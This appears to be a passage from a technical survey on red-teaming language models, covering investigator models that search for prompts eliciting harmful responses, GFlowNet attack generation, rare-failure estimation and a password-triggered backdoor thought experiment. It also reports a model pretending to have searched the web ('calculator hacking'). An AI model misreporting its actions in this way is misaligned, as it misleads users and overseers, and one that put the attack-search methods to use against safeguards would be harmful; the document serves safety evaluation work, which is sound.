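The first term is the elicitation reward, which is higher when the prompt makes the target response more probable. The average of −log q(x | y) is the investigator's entropy, which is higher when its prompts are more varied. The last term penalizes prompts that are not fluent, where P(x) is the prompt's probability under the target model. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and fluency count.

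Training begins with supervised learning. In one experiment, Li and colleagues ran the target model on a million passages of web text and trained the investigator to produce each passage from the model's continuation of it. As with the inverters described earlier, perfect training at this stage would give a posterior, with the distribution of training passages as the prior.

The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO). The investigator writes several prompts for each target, and DPO compares them in pairs, raising the probability of the more effective prompt and lowering that of the other. Some of the resulting investigators mostly told the model to repeat the target. To find other strategies, Li and colleagues trained further investigators, each with a penalty on prompts that the earlier ones were likely to write. The final investigator is an equal mixture of the investigators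 from all rounds. This is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method that can improve a mixture by adding one component at a time.

### What the weights select

For a given target, the objective is highest when q(x | y) is proportional to

P(y | x)^(1/β₁) · P(x)^(β₂/β₁).

This is because dividing the objective by β₁ gives a constant minus the KL divergence from q to this distribution, and that divergence is smallest when the two are equal.

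If both weights are 1, the formula is the likelihood times the prior, so the best investigator samples from the posterior. Li and colleagues point this out, but in their experiment on web text they used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1, so the best investigator draws prompts in proportion to likelihood^(1/0.6) × prior^(1/6). The table applies this to the bank chatbot, using each prompt's share of messages as the prior.

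| Prompt | Both weights 1 (posterior) | β₁ = 0.6, β₂ = 0.1 | Both weights 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain request | 5.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| B: paraphrase | 3.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| C: role-play | 90.6% | 19% | 0.01% |
| D: garbled string | 0.8% | 81% | 99.99% |

C is 499 times as common as D, but the sixth root reduces that ratio to 2.8. D works 4.5 times as often as C, and the exponent of 1/0.6 increases that ratio to 12. An evaluator who treated this investigator's output as the posterior would conclude that garbled strings cause most of the harm, when they cause less than 1% of it.

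The last column shows the effect of DPO with a weight of 0.1, because DPO always weights variety and fluency equally. The paper's equation for the Frank–Wolfe rounds uses 0.1, but its pseudocode uses 0.5. With 0.5, C would get 96% and D 4%, which reverses the answer.

Two other choices favor effective prompts. The fluency term is supposed to compare each prompt with ordinary text, but in the algorithm, DPO compares it with the supervised investigator, which is already conditioned on the target, so the target counts twice. Li and colleagues also draw 25 candidates for each target and keep the one that works best. Doing the same with exact draws from the bank chatbot's posterior would produce D about 19% of the time instead of 0.8%.

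### Why training settles on a few prompts

Without the entropy and fluency terms, the best investigator would always write the single most effective prompt. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this problem, called mode collapse, to maximizing average reward. According to the paper, a penalty for moving away from a reference model only counteracts the collapse and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

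*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty leads to a unique best distribution, in which every option the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but a nonzero probability can still be negligible. With both weights at 0.1, the plain request in the bank example has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, so no evaluator would see it.

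Training can also go wrong before it reaches the optimum. Li and colleagues found that too many rounds of DPO could sharply reduce performance and make the investigator produce gibberish. They think this happens because DPO learns from the investigator's own prompts, which become less and less varied.

### The test on known prefixes

In the web-text experiment, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B continue 4,096 new passages of 64 tokens each. The investigator was given only the continuation and had to find a prefix that made it at least as probable as the original passage did. The scores below are log-probabilities of the continuation, apparently averaged per token. The best score counts only the most effective of several candidate prefixes for each continuation.

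| Investigator | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO improved the average score but cut the entropy by more than half, largely because its prefixes repeated the target. For a passage about the red panda, the first round produced a prefix almost identical to the passage. The second round produced a list of facts about the animal's size and weight, and the third produced the opening of a news story that led into the passage.

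The mixture's average score and entropy are the means of the four rounds' values, but its best score is higher than that of any single round. Different strategies evidently work for different targets, so variety helps the search even though the average prompt is less effective than in round 1.

A varied mixture can still be far from the distribution that the weights define. Suppose we apply the same procedure to the four bank prompts and every round finds its exact optimum. Round 1 puts almost all its probability on D. Round 2 switches to A and B, which are barely penalized because they were almost absent from round 1. Round 3 switches to C, and round 4 returns to D. The mixture is then 50% D, 25% C and 25% A and B combined, while the target is 81% D, 19% C and almost no A or B. More rounds would slowly bring the mixture closer to the target, with A and B still at about 1% after 100 rounds.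 The actual rounds were much less extreme because each used only one iteration of DPO.

### Eliciting false beliefs

Li and colleagues also trained investigators to elicit behaviors described in words. The investigator first writes a response that would fit the description and then a prompt for that response. If both steps sampled from exact posteriors, the two steps together would too.

One set of behaviors to elicit consisted of 3,600 common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry. The target model was Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, and another language model judged whether its answers contained the misconception. With 25 attempts per misconception, the full method elicited 85% of them. The supervised investigator alone elicited 82%, so the later stages added little.

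Combining the 25 attempts from each of three rounds raised the rate to 93%. Individually, the rounds missed 16.3%, 15.1% and 15.6% of the targets. If those failures had been independent, all three rounds would have missed only 0.4% of the targets, but they missed 7%. The rounds therefore tended to fail on the same misconceptions. Still, combining them cut the share of missed targets by about half, though some of that improvement may come from having 75 attempts instead of 25.

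In trials on harmful content, later rounds likewise found different strategies with broadly similar success rates.

### Samplers that aim at the posterior

Importance sampling can correct an investigator that favors the wrong prompts. The evaluator gives each prompt the weight

w(x) = P(x)·P(y | x) / q(x | y),

which is small for prompts that the investigator writes too often. The average weight also estimates Z, the evidence. Take 1,000 prompts from the investigator in the middle column of the bank table, about 813 copies of D and 187 of C. After weighting, C has 99% of the total and D has 1%, which is far closer to the posterior. But the sample probably contains no A or B, so their combined 8.6% is missing, and no weighting can restore prompts that never appeared.

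Sequential Monte Carlo applies such weights while the text is still being written. It extends many texts at once, one token at a time, and periodically drops the unpromising ones and copies the promising ones. To do this well, it has to estimate how good each unfinished text is likely to become. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains a network, called a twist function, to make these estimates, and uses the method to sample responses with some rare property. In one test, ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce a qualifying story. To sample prompts instead, the twist function would have to estimate how probable the target response will be once the prompt is complete.

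Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one prompt and repeatedly proposes a change. If the proposals are symmetric, the sampler accepts a move from x to x′ with probability

min(1, P(x′)·P(y | x′) / (P(x)·P(y | x))).

The sampler can run without knowing Z, because Z cancels. For the bank chatbot, it would accept a proposed move from C to D 0.9% of the time and a move from D to C every time. Over a long run, it visits each prompt in proportion to its posterior probability. Text is difficult to sample this way because most practical changes are small. A prompt halfway between a role-play and a plain request may be neither fluent nor effective, so the chain can stay in one family of prompts for a very long time. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) notes that DeepBach, a music generator, fills gaps in scores with an approximate version of this method.

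Both methods start again for each target. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train a model to write each text with a probability proportional to a chosen reward. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) used them to train language models to continue sentences and fill in missing parts of stories. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied them to red-teaming, the search for prompts that elicit harmful responses. Their training loss for a prompt x is

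(log(Z·q(x) / R(x)))²,

where R(x) is the reward and the model learns Z along with q. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then q(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the desired distribution.

The reward in Lee and colleagues' study combines a classifier's judgment of the responses with the prompt's fluency, each raised to its own exponent. The results depended heavily on these exponents. Three of their example prompts were almost equally effective but had log-probabilities as text of about −26, −83 and −88. With a fluency exponent of 1, the first would be about 10²⁵ times as probable as the second.

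This reward averages the logarithms of the classifier's scores instead of the scores themselves, so it does not give the posterior even with both exponents at 1. Suppose the classifier gives harmful responses a score of 0.99 and harmless ones 0.001. The role-play prompt C, which works 20% of the time, has an average score of about 0.20, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a score of 0.004. The reward therefore penalizes prompts that work only some of the time, as most prompts do when a model samples its responses.

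A standard reinforcement-learning method collapsed to a single prompt in the same study. The GFlowNet gave varied prompts, but few of them worked on models with safety training. To fix this, Lee and colleagues collected every prompt that passed set thresholds for effectiveness and fluency, then retrained the original model on them with equal weight. This produced many more effective prompts, but the final model no longer samples in proportion to the reward.

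More recent uses of GFlowNets also concentrate on variety and effectiveness. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists two extensions from 2025, one that combines GFlowNets with active learning for red-teaming and another that generates varied prompts for image models. *GFlowPO* uses a GFlowNet to find prompts that improve a model's performance. It updates its prior during the search from a memory of earlier prompts, so there may be no fixed posterior to compare its prompts with.

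### A model small enough to check

In *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (July 2026), Baker, Pathak and colleagues studied elicitation on transformers so simple that much of the exact answer is available. They trained one on sequences of zeros and ones from coins with randomly chosen biases, and another on sequences in which each symbol's probability depended on the previous symbol.

If the first model learned its task perfectly, it would treat a prompt as evidence about the coin. Its prediction would be an average over all possible biases, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the prompt. Baker and colleagues call this distribution over biases the latent posterior, and a trained model only approximates it. An investigator of unsafe behavior wants a different distribution, the one over prompts given an output.

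Baker and colleagues' method, posterior prefix tuning, uses the latent posterior to search for one good prompt. It runs the model 5,000 times with no prompt and estimates a coin's bias from each long sequence the model generates. It then adjusts the proportion of ones in a planned prompt until the coins that best fit the prompt are those most likely to produce the desired continuation, and converts the plan into a string of symbols. The 5,000 runs don't depend on the desired behavior, so the method can reuse them for any number of behaviors without running the model again.

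Baker and colleagues compared posterior prefix tuning with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard search that uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The results were mixed. In one task for the second model, 0 stands for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one, and the goal is a balanced continuation, either 0101 or 0011. There are only 64 possible six-symbol prompts, so they could test them all. One version of posterior prefix tuning found the best prompt in all ten runs, which produced balanced brackets 59% of the time, while GCG's prompts averaged 29%.

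With 50-symbol prompts, GCG produced balanced brackets 61% of the time and posterior prefix tuning only 1% to 2%. Random symbols would be balanced 12.5% of the time, so posterior prefix tuning had steered the model away from the goal. The prompt's last symbol is a likely cause. A long alternating prompt makes the model keep alternating, so it continues with 0101 if the prompt ends in 1, but with 1010, which is not balanced, if the prompt ends in 0. On another task for the same model, imitating a chosen pattern of transitions, posterior prefix tuning usually beat GCG at both prompt lengths.

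Unlike deployed chatbots, these models have a vocabulary of only two symbols, and the experiments score only the next four symbols. The method also requires a short mathematical description of everything the model might be doing, such as a coin's bias. Baker and colleagues say real transformers fit the latent-posterior picture loosely at best.

### Checking a sampler

Effective sample size is a common check on weighted samples. It is

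(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single sample dominates. For the 1,000 weighted prompts from the bank investigator, it is about 190. That looks healthy, but the sample has missed A and B entirely. Effective sample size is a useful warning when it is low, but a high value can't rule out missing prompts.

Baker and colleagues recorded the effective sample size in every run, and it didn't reliably predict success. In the bracket task with 50 symbols, where their method failed, the effective sample size was about 7% of the 5,000 samples. In one of the pattern tasks it was only 3%, but the method did much better than GCG.

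Another check is to rerun the sampler from a different starting point. If two long runs give C probabilities of 90% and 20%, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both runs may have missed the same prompts. Baker and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. Lee and colleagues averaged some of their success rates over five runs, but similar success rates don't show that the runs produced similar prompts.

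The most informative check is to test a method on a problem with a known answer. Baker and colleagues knew the distribution of coins in the training data, so they could compare it with the one they recovered from the model. Zhao and colleagues chose some targets that they could also sample exactly, though slowly, by generating text until some of it qualified. One exact sample is enough to calculate an upper bound on log Z, and sequential Monte Carlo already provides a lower bound. If the two bounds are nearly equal, the sampler must be close to its target.

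With an accurate Z, Zhao and colleagues could also estimate the KL divergence in both directions. The divergence from the sampler to the target is large when the sampler often writes texts it should rarely write, and the divergence from the target to the sampler is large when the sampler misses texts it should write. In infilling, where the sampler has to write text that leads to a given ending, PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, had a divergence of 19.4 from sampler to target and 14.1 from target to sampler. Zhao and colleagues' method had 23.9 and 8.9. PPO wrote fewer unsuitable texts but missed more of the suitable ones, which is the usual sign of mode collapse.

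Infilling is the closest of their tasks to finding a prompt, and it was by far the hardest. Even the best method had a divergence of 4.9 from the target to the sampler, so a typical correct text was about 130 times less probable under the sampler than it should have been. For product reviews with a chosen sentiment, the lowest divergence was 0.47.

| Study | What it measured | Does this test closeness to the target distribution? |
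|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Effectiveness, fluency and entropy | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Effectiveness and diversity | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Bounds on log Z and KL divergence in both directions | Yes, for responses and infilling |
| Baker and colleagues | Recovery of a known prior, effective sample size and the best of 64 prompts | Only for the distribution over coins |

Li and colleagues' test on known prefixes could provide a check of this kind with almost no extra work. If the prior is the distribution of web passages and the model decodes greedily, each original prefix is an exact draw from the posterior given its continuation. Across the 4,096 targets, a correct sampler's prefixes would therefore match the originals in average length, mix of topics, amount of repetition and any other property, apart from chance differences.

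A correct sampler's prompts would also match the original prompts in effectiveness. In a smaller test with described answers, the original prompts had an average score of −0.77, compared with −1.13 for the supervised investigator and −0.70 for the version with DPO in both steps. By this measure, the supervised investigator's prompts were less effective than a correct sampler's would be, and the DPO version's were slightly more effective. Choosing the best of 25 candidates may explain the DPO version's higher score.

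### When no fast sampler exists

Some posteriors are hard for any method to sample from, so better training can't fix every sampler. Finding a prompt for a given output means conditioning on text that comes after the prompt. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of calculating the probability that a text of T tokens ends in the word "love". The direct method adds up the probabilities of every text with that ending, and the number of such texts grows exponentially with T.

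Pachet and Roy prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no shortcut works for every language model. They build a model that first writes a random string of zeros and ones, where each digit sets one variable in a logical formula to true or false. If those values make the formula true, the model stops immediately. Otherwise, it writes another symbol before stopping. The probability that it stops immediately is the proportion of strings that make the formula true. Calculating this probability is equivalent to counting those strings, which computer scientists consider even harder than finding one.

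If we treat the string as the prompt and stopping at once as the target, that probability is Z, and sampling from the posterior means finding a string that makes the formula true. Pachet and Roy also prove that finding the most probable complete text is NP-hard, so no fast general method for it is known. Taking only the best prompt, as regularization does, therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty. Both proofs concern exact answers and specially constructed models, so many ordinary targets may be much easier.

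Cryptography gives a stronger result. A one-way function f is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, even for typical inputs. Researchers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. If they do exist, an ordinary program can easily choose a random X, keep it in memory, and write f(X) followed by X. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a generator whose only memory is the text it has already written can't do this efficiently, because after writing f(X) it would have to work out a matching X from f(X) alone. For example, such a generator can't efficiently write a large number followed by its prime factors unless factoring is easy.

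An investigator and previous-token prediction are in the same position, because both start from the output and never had the prompt in memory. Arnon and colleagues allow each step of the generator to be any program of reasonable size, regardless of how it was trained or designed, so more training data would not remove the obstacle. A generator can avoid this obstacle by storing X privately before writing f(X), or by writing X first and then inserting f(X) in front of it. Neither method helps an evaluator, who starts with a fixed output and can't choose the prompt first.

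Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, can face the same obstacle. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) uses a one-way function to construct a case where generating a complete sample is fast, but generating the missing part of a sample to match a given part is slow.

Most unsafe behaviors probably have many prompts that are easier to find than the input of a one-way function, as investigators' high success rates suggest. The hardness results matter most for behaviors that someone has hidden on purpose. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful instructions only after a long random password, and stores f(password), where f is a one-way function, instead of the password itself. An evaluator could test any proposed password in one run, but would have no practical way to find the right one, even with the chatbot's complete code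 and weights.

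## Which findings about eliciting prompts are stable enough to report?

After searching, an evaluator has to report a finding that other people can check and act on, such as the prompt that worked best, a list of strategies, the probability of the behavior under a stated distribution of prompts, or the claim that no prompt produces it. Any of these findings can change when someone rewords a prompt, switches graders, draws new samples or updates the model, but some change far more easily than others.

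### One prompt

A saved prompt and the harmful response it produced prove that this version of the model can produce that response. Later samples can't change that, and anyone who distrusts the grader can read the response. A claim that the prompt is the *best* one is much less reliable. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts 20 times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 10%. The luckiest prompt will probably succeed at least 7 times, so the evaluator would report a rate of 35% or more for a prompt that is no better than the rest. Running the winner again with fresh samples would correct the rate, but a second evaluator who repeated the search would probably still find a different winner.

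Small changes to a prompt can also change many individual answers while barely affecting average accuracy. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 11,000 classification questions and repeated them with small changes. Adding one space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers, or about 5%. Some may have changed for other reasons, because hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. Accuracy was 78.6% originally, 78.5% with a space at the start and 78.4% with one at the end. But turning on ChatGPT's JSON setting, with the same prompt, lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 73.2%.

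Newer models can be much more sensitive than this when the request is harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used another model to rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trickery, and estimated how often each version would get a harmful response from small open models. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated probability of about one in a million. Asking how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently" raised the estimate to 19%. That was the most effective of the 25 rewrites. Direct sampling supported the high estimates, but one in a million is too low to check with the 10,000 direct samples used elsewhere in the paper.

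A prompt that works on one model can also fail on another, as some of the evil twins did, and a quantized copy counts as another model. A useful report of a single prompt therefore gives the model version, the sampling settings and the number of successes in fresh runs.

### A list of strategies

A strategy covers many prompts, so findings about strategies depend less on exact wording. For example, telling the model to repeat a text works in many phrasings, which an evaluator can confirm by testing a few dozen of them. However, two teams can report different numbers of strategies from the same prompts if they group them differently. One team may count playing a fraudster and playing a fraud-prevention trainer as one strategy, while another counts them as two. Grouping prompts by the fix that would block them, as suggested earlier for auditors, at least gives both teams a criterion they can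 test.

More searching can also turn up strategies that the list lacks. The Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next working prompt will use a new strategy. If 10 of 200 working prompts each use a strategy that none of the others use, that chance is about 10/200, or 5%. This holds only while the same method keeps searching the same model. A different method may find strategies that the original one would never reach.

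The number of eliciting prompts found is a poor measure of risk. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) separates testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail in use. In a classic study of nine IBM software products, about a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

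A type of failure can also recur in a later model even when the forecast of its frequency is wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.4 still did this, but their forecast of the rate, 1.7 per 100,000 responses, was 21 times too low.

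### The probability under a stated distribution

To report a probability, the evaluator has to say where the prompts come from. For the invented bank chatbot and its original mix of messages, the probability of the harmful response is the evidence Z, or 1.1%. Z is more stable than the posterior over prompts. An error of δ in the likelihoods moves Z by at most δ, because Z is an average of the likelihoods, but it can move the posterior by up to δ/Z. Changing the prior moves Z by no more than the total variation between the old prior and the new one. When some messages moved from C to D in the earlier example, Z rose by less than one percentage point, while D replaced C as the most probable prompt.

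This limits absolute changes but not relative ones. If Z is one in a million, moving 0.001 of the prior to prompts that always cause the behavior would multiply Z by about 1,000.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how much the choice of prompt distribution matters. They generated random 40-token prompts from the embeddings of a small language model and estimated how often a target model would answer with at least 20,000 tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B did so 54.5% of the time with prompts based on its own embeddings and 0.9% of the time with prompts based on those of Qwen3-0.6B. Across their experiments, switching embeddings changed the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. Neither figure is the model's "true" failure rate, and Eshra and colleagues say that none of their estimates describes real use.

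Fixing the prompt distribution makes it possible to compare models. With the same prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B, the rates for ten open models ranged from 0.4% to 100%.

### No failures in 10,000 trials

Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 prompts at random from a chatbot's traffic, samples one response to each and finds no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is

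(1 − p)^10,000.

If 10,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 0.03%, because at that rate the probability of seeing no failures is 5%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. At a million messages a day, a 0.03% failure rate would still mean 300 failures daily.

According to Zhao, this kind of calculation assumes independent draws from the same distribution, a fixed configuration and an accurate judge. If the 10,000 prompts were 100 requests in 100 wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the evaluator would have only 100 independent trials and the bound would be 3%. If the judge missed half of all failures, the bound would be 0.06%. If the model were updated, the bound would not apply to the new version unless the evaluator had separate evidence that the update changed little.

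Like the guarantee from 368 samples, the bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. Suppose the bank has fixed its chatbot so that only D still elicits harmful responses. These now make up 0.009% of responses, and 10,000 trials would produce none about 41% of the time. The resulting bound of 0.03% would be correct. But if D spread online until it made up 5% of messages, the failure rate would be 4.5%, or 150 times the bound, without any change to the model.

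The evaluator also can't tell from an average whether the risk is concentrated. A rate of 0.01% could mean that 1% of prompts fail 1% of the time, or that one prompt in 10,000 fails every time. The second case is worse if an attacker finds the prompt.

### Repeated samples and fallible graders

The number of responses per prompt can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models. They recorded the share of requests that got a harmful response, first with one greedy response per request and then with 10,000 sampled responses per request.

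| Model | One greedy response | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples. With fewer samples, Llama had looked safer.

Counting requests with "at least one" harmful response makes the result very sensitive to false alarms. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, these errors alone would mark 63% of requests as having produced something harmful. Olmo's figure was 17.9%, so if errors were spread evenly, the grader in this study, a language model trained for the task, can't have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of Olmo's responses. Errors could still account for some of that figure, and Angell and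 colleagues name fallible graders as a limitation.

Rates have the same problem when the behavior is rare. If it occurs once in 10,000 responses and the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate. People can check the flagged responses by hand, since there are few of them. Instances of the behavior that the grader missed are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the remaining responses.

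### Estimating rare behaviors

Plain sampling becomes impractical when the behavior's probability p is small. Seeing the behavior once takes 1/p trials on average, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p. With n trials, the standard error of the estimate of p is about √(p/n), so reducing it to 10% of p takes about 100/p trials. For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 responses, that is a million trials.

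Importance sampling, which can correct the output of a biased investigator, can also estimate p with far fewer trials. For the bank chatbot for which only D works, p is 0.00009. The evaluator could make D half of the test prompts instead of one in 10,000, and count each harmful response as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. About 45% of the tests would produce a harmful response, so the estimate would average 0.45 × 0.0002 = 0.00009, which equals p. After 1,000 trials the standard error would be about 3.5% of p. Plain sampling would need about nine million trials to reach the same precision.

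Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a single prompt whose responses vary. They add a "steering vector" to the model's hidden states to make harmful responses more common, and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

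*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling on benchmark questions that models almost always get right. The method learns which kinds of questions a model tends to fail and samples those more often. For error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, the standard error was about 1% of the rate. Plain sampling would need 10 million to 100 million trials to match that.

In these cases, the evaluator knew roughly where the failures were. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested what happens when the method has to find them. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple distributions of random prompts, such as strings of Spanish tokens. For each combination of model and distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens, each of which the model ranked first on somewhere between one in 100,000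 and one in a billion prompts. They knew these probabilities from running about 4.3 billion prompts per combination, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000.

One importance sampler changes a prompt token by token, using gradients to favor changes that raise the target token's logit. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the target token. It records the model's last activations on 65,000 ordinary prompts, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. It then counts how many of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial activations would make the target the top token. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only roughly true.

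On the four-layer model, the importance sampler was typically off by a factor of about 5 and activation extrapolation by a factor of about 9, while guessing the same number for every target was off by a factor of 14. These factors are the exponentials of the root-mean-square errors in natural logarithms. They understate the error a real evaluator would face, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using targets whose true probabilities they knew, and a real evaluator would not have such targets.

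In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the same models and targets without that adjustment. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no working prompt and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Their method was less biased, but its estimates varied more. It did better on most comparisons that treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but activation extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. An evaluator should therefore decide which kind of error is worse before choosing a method.

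Eshra and colleagues reach rare behaviors in stages. To estimate how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes at least 20,000 tokens at its high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses exceeded 878 tokens. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those responses and kept only the changes that still led to more than 878 tokens, until they again had 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of these responses exceeded 1,719 tokens, and in the next round 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is

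0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

This took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would have found about one such case in the same number. In four experiments with more common behaviors, the average of five runs agreed with plain sampling, and Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range they could check this way. The method also needs a behavior that varies by degree, such as response length. With a harmful instruction that is either present or absent, the search would have no intermediate values to improve through.

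### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

A developer who has tested only 1,000 prompts may want to know how likely the worst of 100,000 is to elicit a behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt elicits the behavior and extrapolate from the ten highest. They convert each of these probabilities p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.

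For example, suppose one prompt in 100 elicits the behavior with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 with at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the trend continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The developer should then expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to elicit the behavior about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in the test came close to that rate.

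Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler statistical model. They report that 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time.

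Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When Jones and colleagues instead sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of information, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although this was a smaller experiment. In all their tests, the new prompts came from the same source as the old ones, so they did not test what happens when users or attackers change what they ask.

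Angell and colleagues use their estimates to forecast the chance that at least one of n new requests will exceed a chosen probability of harm. If 1% of requests exceed it, the chance that at least one of 300 new requests will is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Their forecasts were accurate when they split the rewritten requests at random into a test set and a "deployment" set. But a random split probably puts rewordings of the same request in both sets, which makes the forecast easier than it would be for unfamiliar requests.

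Williams and colleagues tested forecasts of a new model's misbehavior against real deployments. They took conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. They used the rate of misbehavior in these responses as the forecast. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior and three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate that the same grader later measured in real use.

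For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Rates also drifted within a single deployment, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of this. A reported rate therefore needs a date as well as a model version.

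The team also tested forecasts using data available to outsiders: WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For misaligned actions, hiding the model's private reasoning from the grader raised the error from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. An outside evaluator without private logs or private reasoning can therefore make a rough forecast of fairly common behaviors. Rare behaviors are harder to forecast because a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

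### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is weaker evidence than 10,000 failure-free random trials. The random trials give an upper bound on the failure rate because each prompt had a known chance of selection. A search chooses its prompts by following gradients or an investigator's habits, so the failure-free formula doesn't apply to it. It may find nothing because no prompt works, or because the method didn't reach the prompts that do. In the 50-symbol bracket task described earlier, for example, an evaluator who used only posterior prefix tuning would have missed the far better prompts that GCG found.

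Baker and colleagues point out that there are too many possible prompts to try them all, so testing can miss a dangerous one. Even in their two-symbol vocabulary, there are about 10¹⁵ prompts of 50 symbols, which would take 36 years to test at a million per second.

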